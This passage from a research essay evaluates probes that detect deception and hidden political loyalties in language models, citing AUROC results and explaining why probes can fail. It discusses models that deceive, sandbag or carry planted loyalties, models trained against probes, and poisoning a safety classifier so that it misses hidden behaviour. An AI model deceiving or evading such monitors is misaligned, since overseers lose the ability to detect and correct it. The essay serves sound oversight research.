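Researchers have put deception probes through harder tests than probes for ideology or persuasion. The results give some idea of how well probes might work when a model is concealing information.

| | Deception probes | Ideology and persuasion probes |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Researchers often instruct a model to be honest or deceptive | Votes, party membership, donations or annotations |
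| Ground truth | Clear for many factual answers, less clear for intent | Experts may disagree about the construct's definition |
| Results in favourable tests | AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 | AUROC of 0.935 for party in Tam's study of alignment training |
| Harder tests | Models rewarded for deceiving, and models trained against the probe | Mainly new topics, languages and roles |

The favourable figures for deception come from earlier research cited in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). The paper also cites the fall to 0.376 in the coding experiments of Taufeeque and colleagues, and a figure of 0.374 for models prompted to deceive. Both figures mean that the probes tended to rank cases in the wrong order. Reversing the order would turn 0.376 into 0.624, which is still poor, and an overseer would have to know when to reverse it.

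A probe can rank cases backwards even when the model still represents the truth. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let a be 1 if the model is about to affirm the statement and −1 if it is about to deny it. In honest conversations a = t, so these two probes give identical scores:

score A = t

score B = a

When the model lies about every statement, a = −t. Score A remains perfect, but score B ranks every false statement above every true one, giving an AUROC of 0. A researcher who trains only on honest conversations can't tell which probe they have. If they train on equal numbers of honest and deceptive conversations, a no longer predicts t, so training favours score A.

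Experiments in *The Truth Was Never Gone* fit this explanation. Truth probes trained only on honest contexts scored near zero at the final layer in deceptive contexts. Probes trained on both kinds of context scored 1.000, including on a model that had learned to give false answers because training rewarded them.

This is encouraging, but it requires examples of deception. For political loyalty, the equivalent would be models that have a partisan aim known to researchers but give answers that look neutral. Ordinary speeches wouldn't work, because politicians usually argue for the position that the label records.

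Other explanations for the failures remain possible. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) lists four:

- Deception has a single direction that is easy to mask.
- It has several dimensions, and the probe reads only part of them.
- The probe detects a correlate, such as the model's uncertainty.
- The training examples were too narrow.

The study tests only models instructed to deceive, so it can't establish which explanation applies to models that deceive without instructions.

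The choice of training examples matters. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. The best single probe improved AUROC by only 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. But experiments on artificial data suggest that an overseer who knows the type of deception in advance can often get some of this benefit. The word "deception" may therefore cover as wide a range of things as "ideology" does.

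### What carries over from fairness tests

The matched comparisons that Karvonen and Marks used to test for hiring bias also work as a test for loyalty. When Lamerton and Roger gave auditors full information about the 7B model, it showed the behaviour in 18% of responses to prompts naming the principal, compared with 4% to 8% for prompts naming four other politicians.

The auditors could make the comparison only because they knew which name to test and what would trigger the behaviour. Hiring auditors know that race and gender may matter, and they can check the decision on every CV. An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty may have no list of names to test and no example of the harmful behaviour.

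Concealment may also remove the evidence that made a probe accurate. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* studied probes for bias, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Removing text that revealed the behaviour, such as an instruction in the system prompt or the model's written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. A probe validated on openly biased answers could therefore fail when a model's text does not reveal its bias.

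An attacker may also interfere with the monitor. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites research in which just 32 harmful training examples made a safety classifier miss what an attacker wanted to hide. A developer testing for ordinary hiring bias seldom has to consider this, but anyone looking for a planted loyalty should get the monitor's training data and software from people who couldn't have altered the model.

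Researchers could test the power view by giving auditors a mixture of ordinary models and models loyal to different people, some with the same politics, without revealing which were which. One group of auditors would use probes for ideology, persuasion and deception, and another would use prompts with the same budget. If the probes helped auditors pick out the loyal models but not distinguish between models loyal to two politicians with the same views, the auditors would have detected the politics of the person a model served but not that person's identity.
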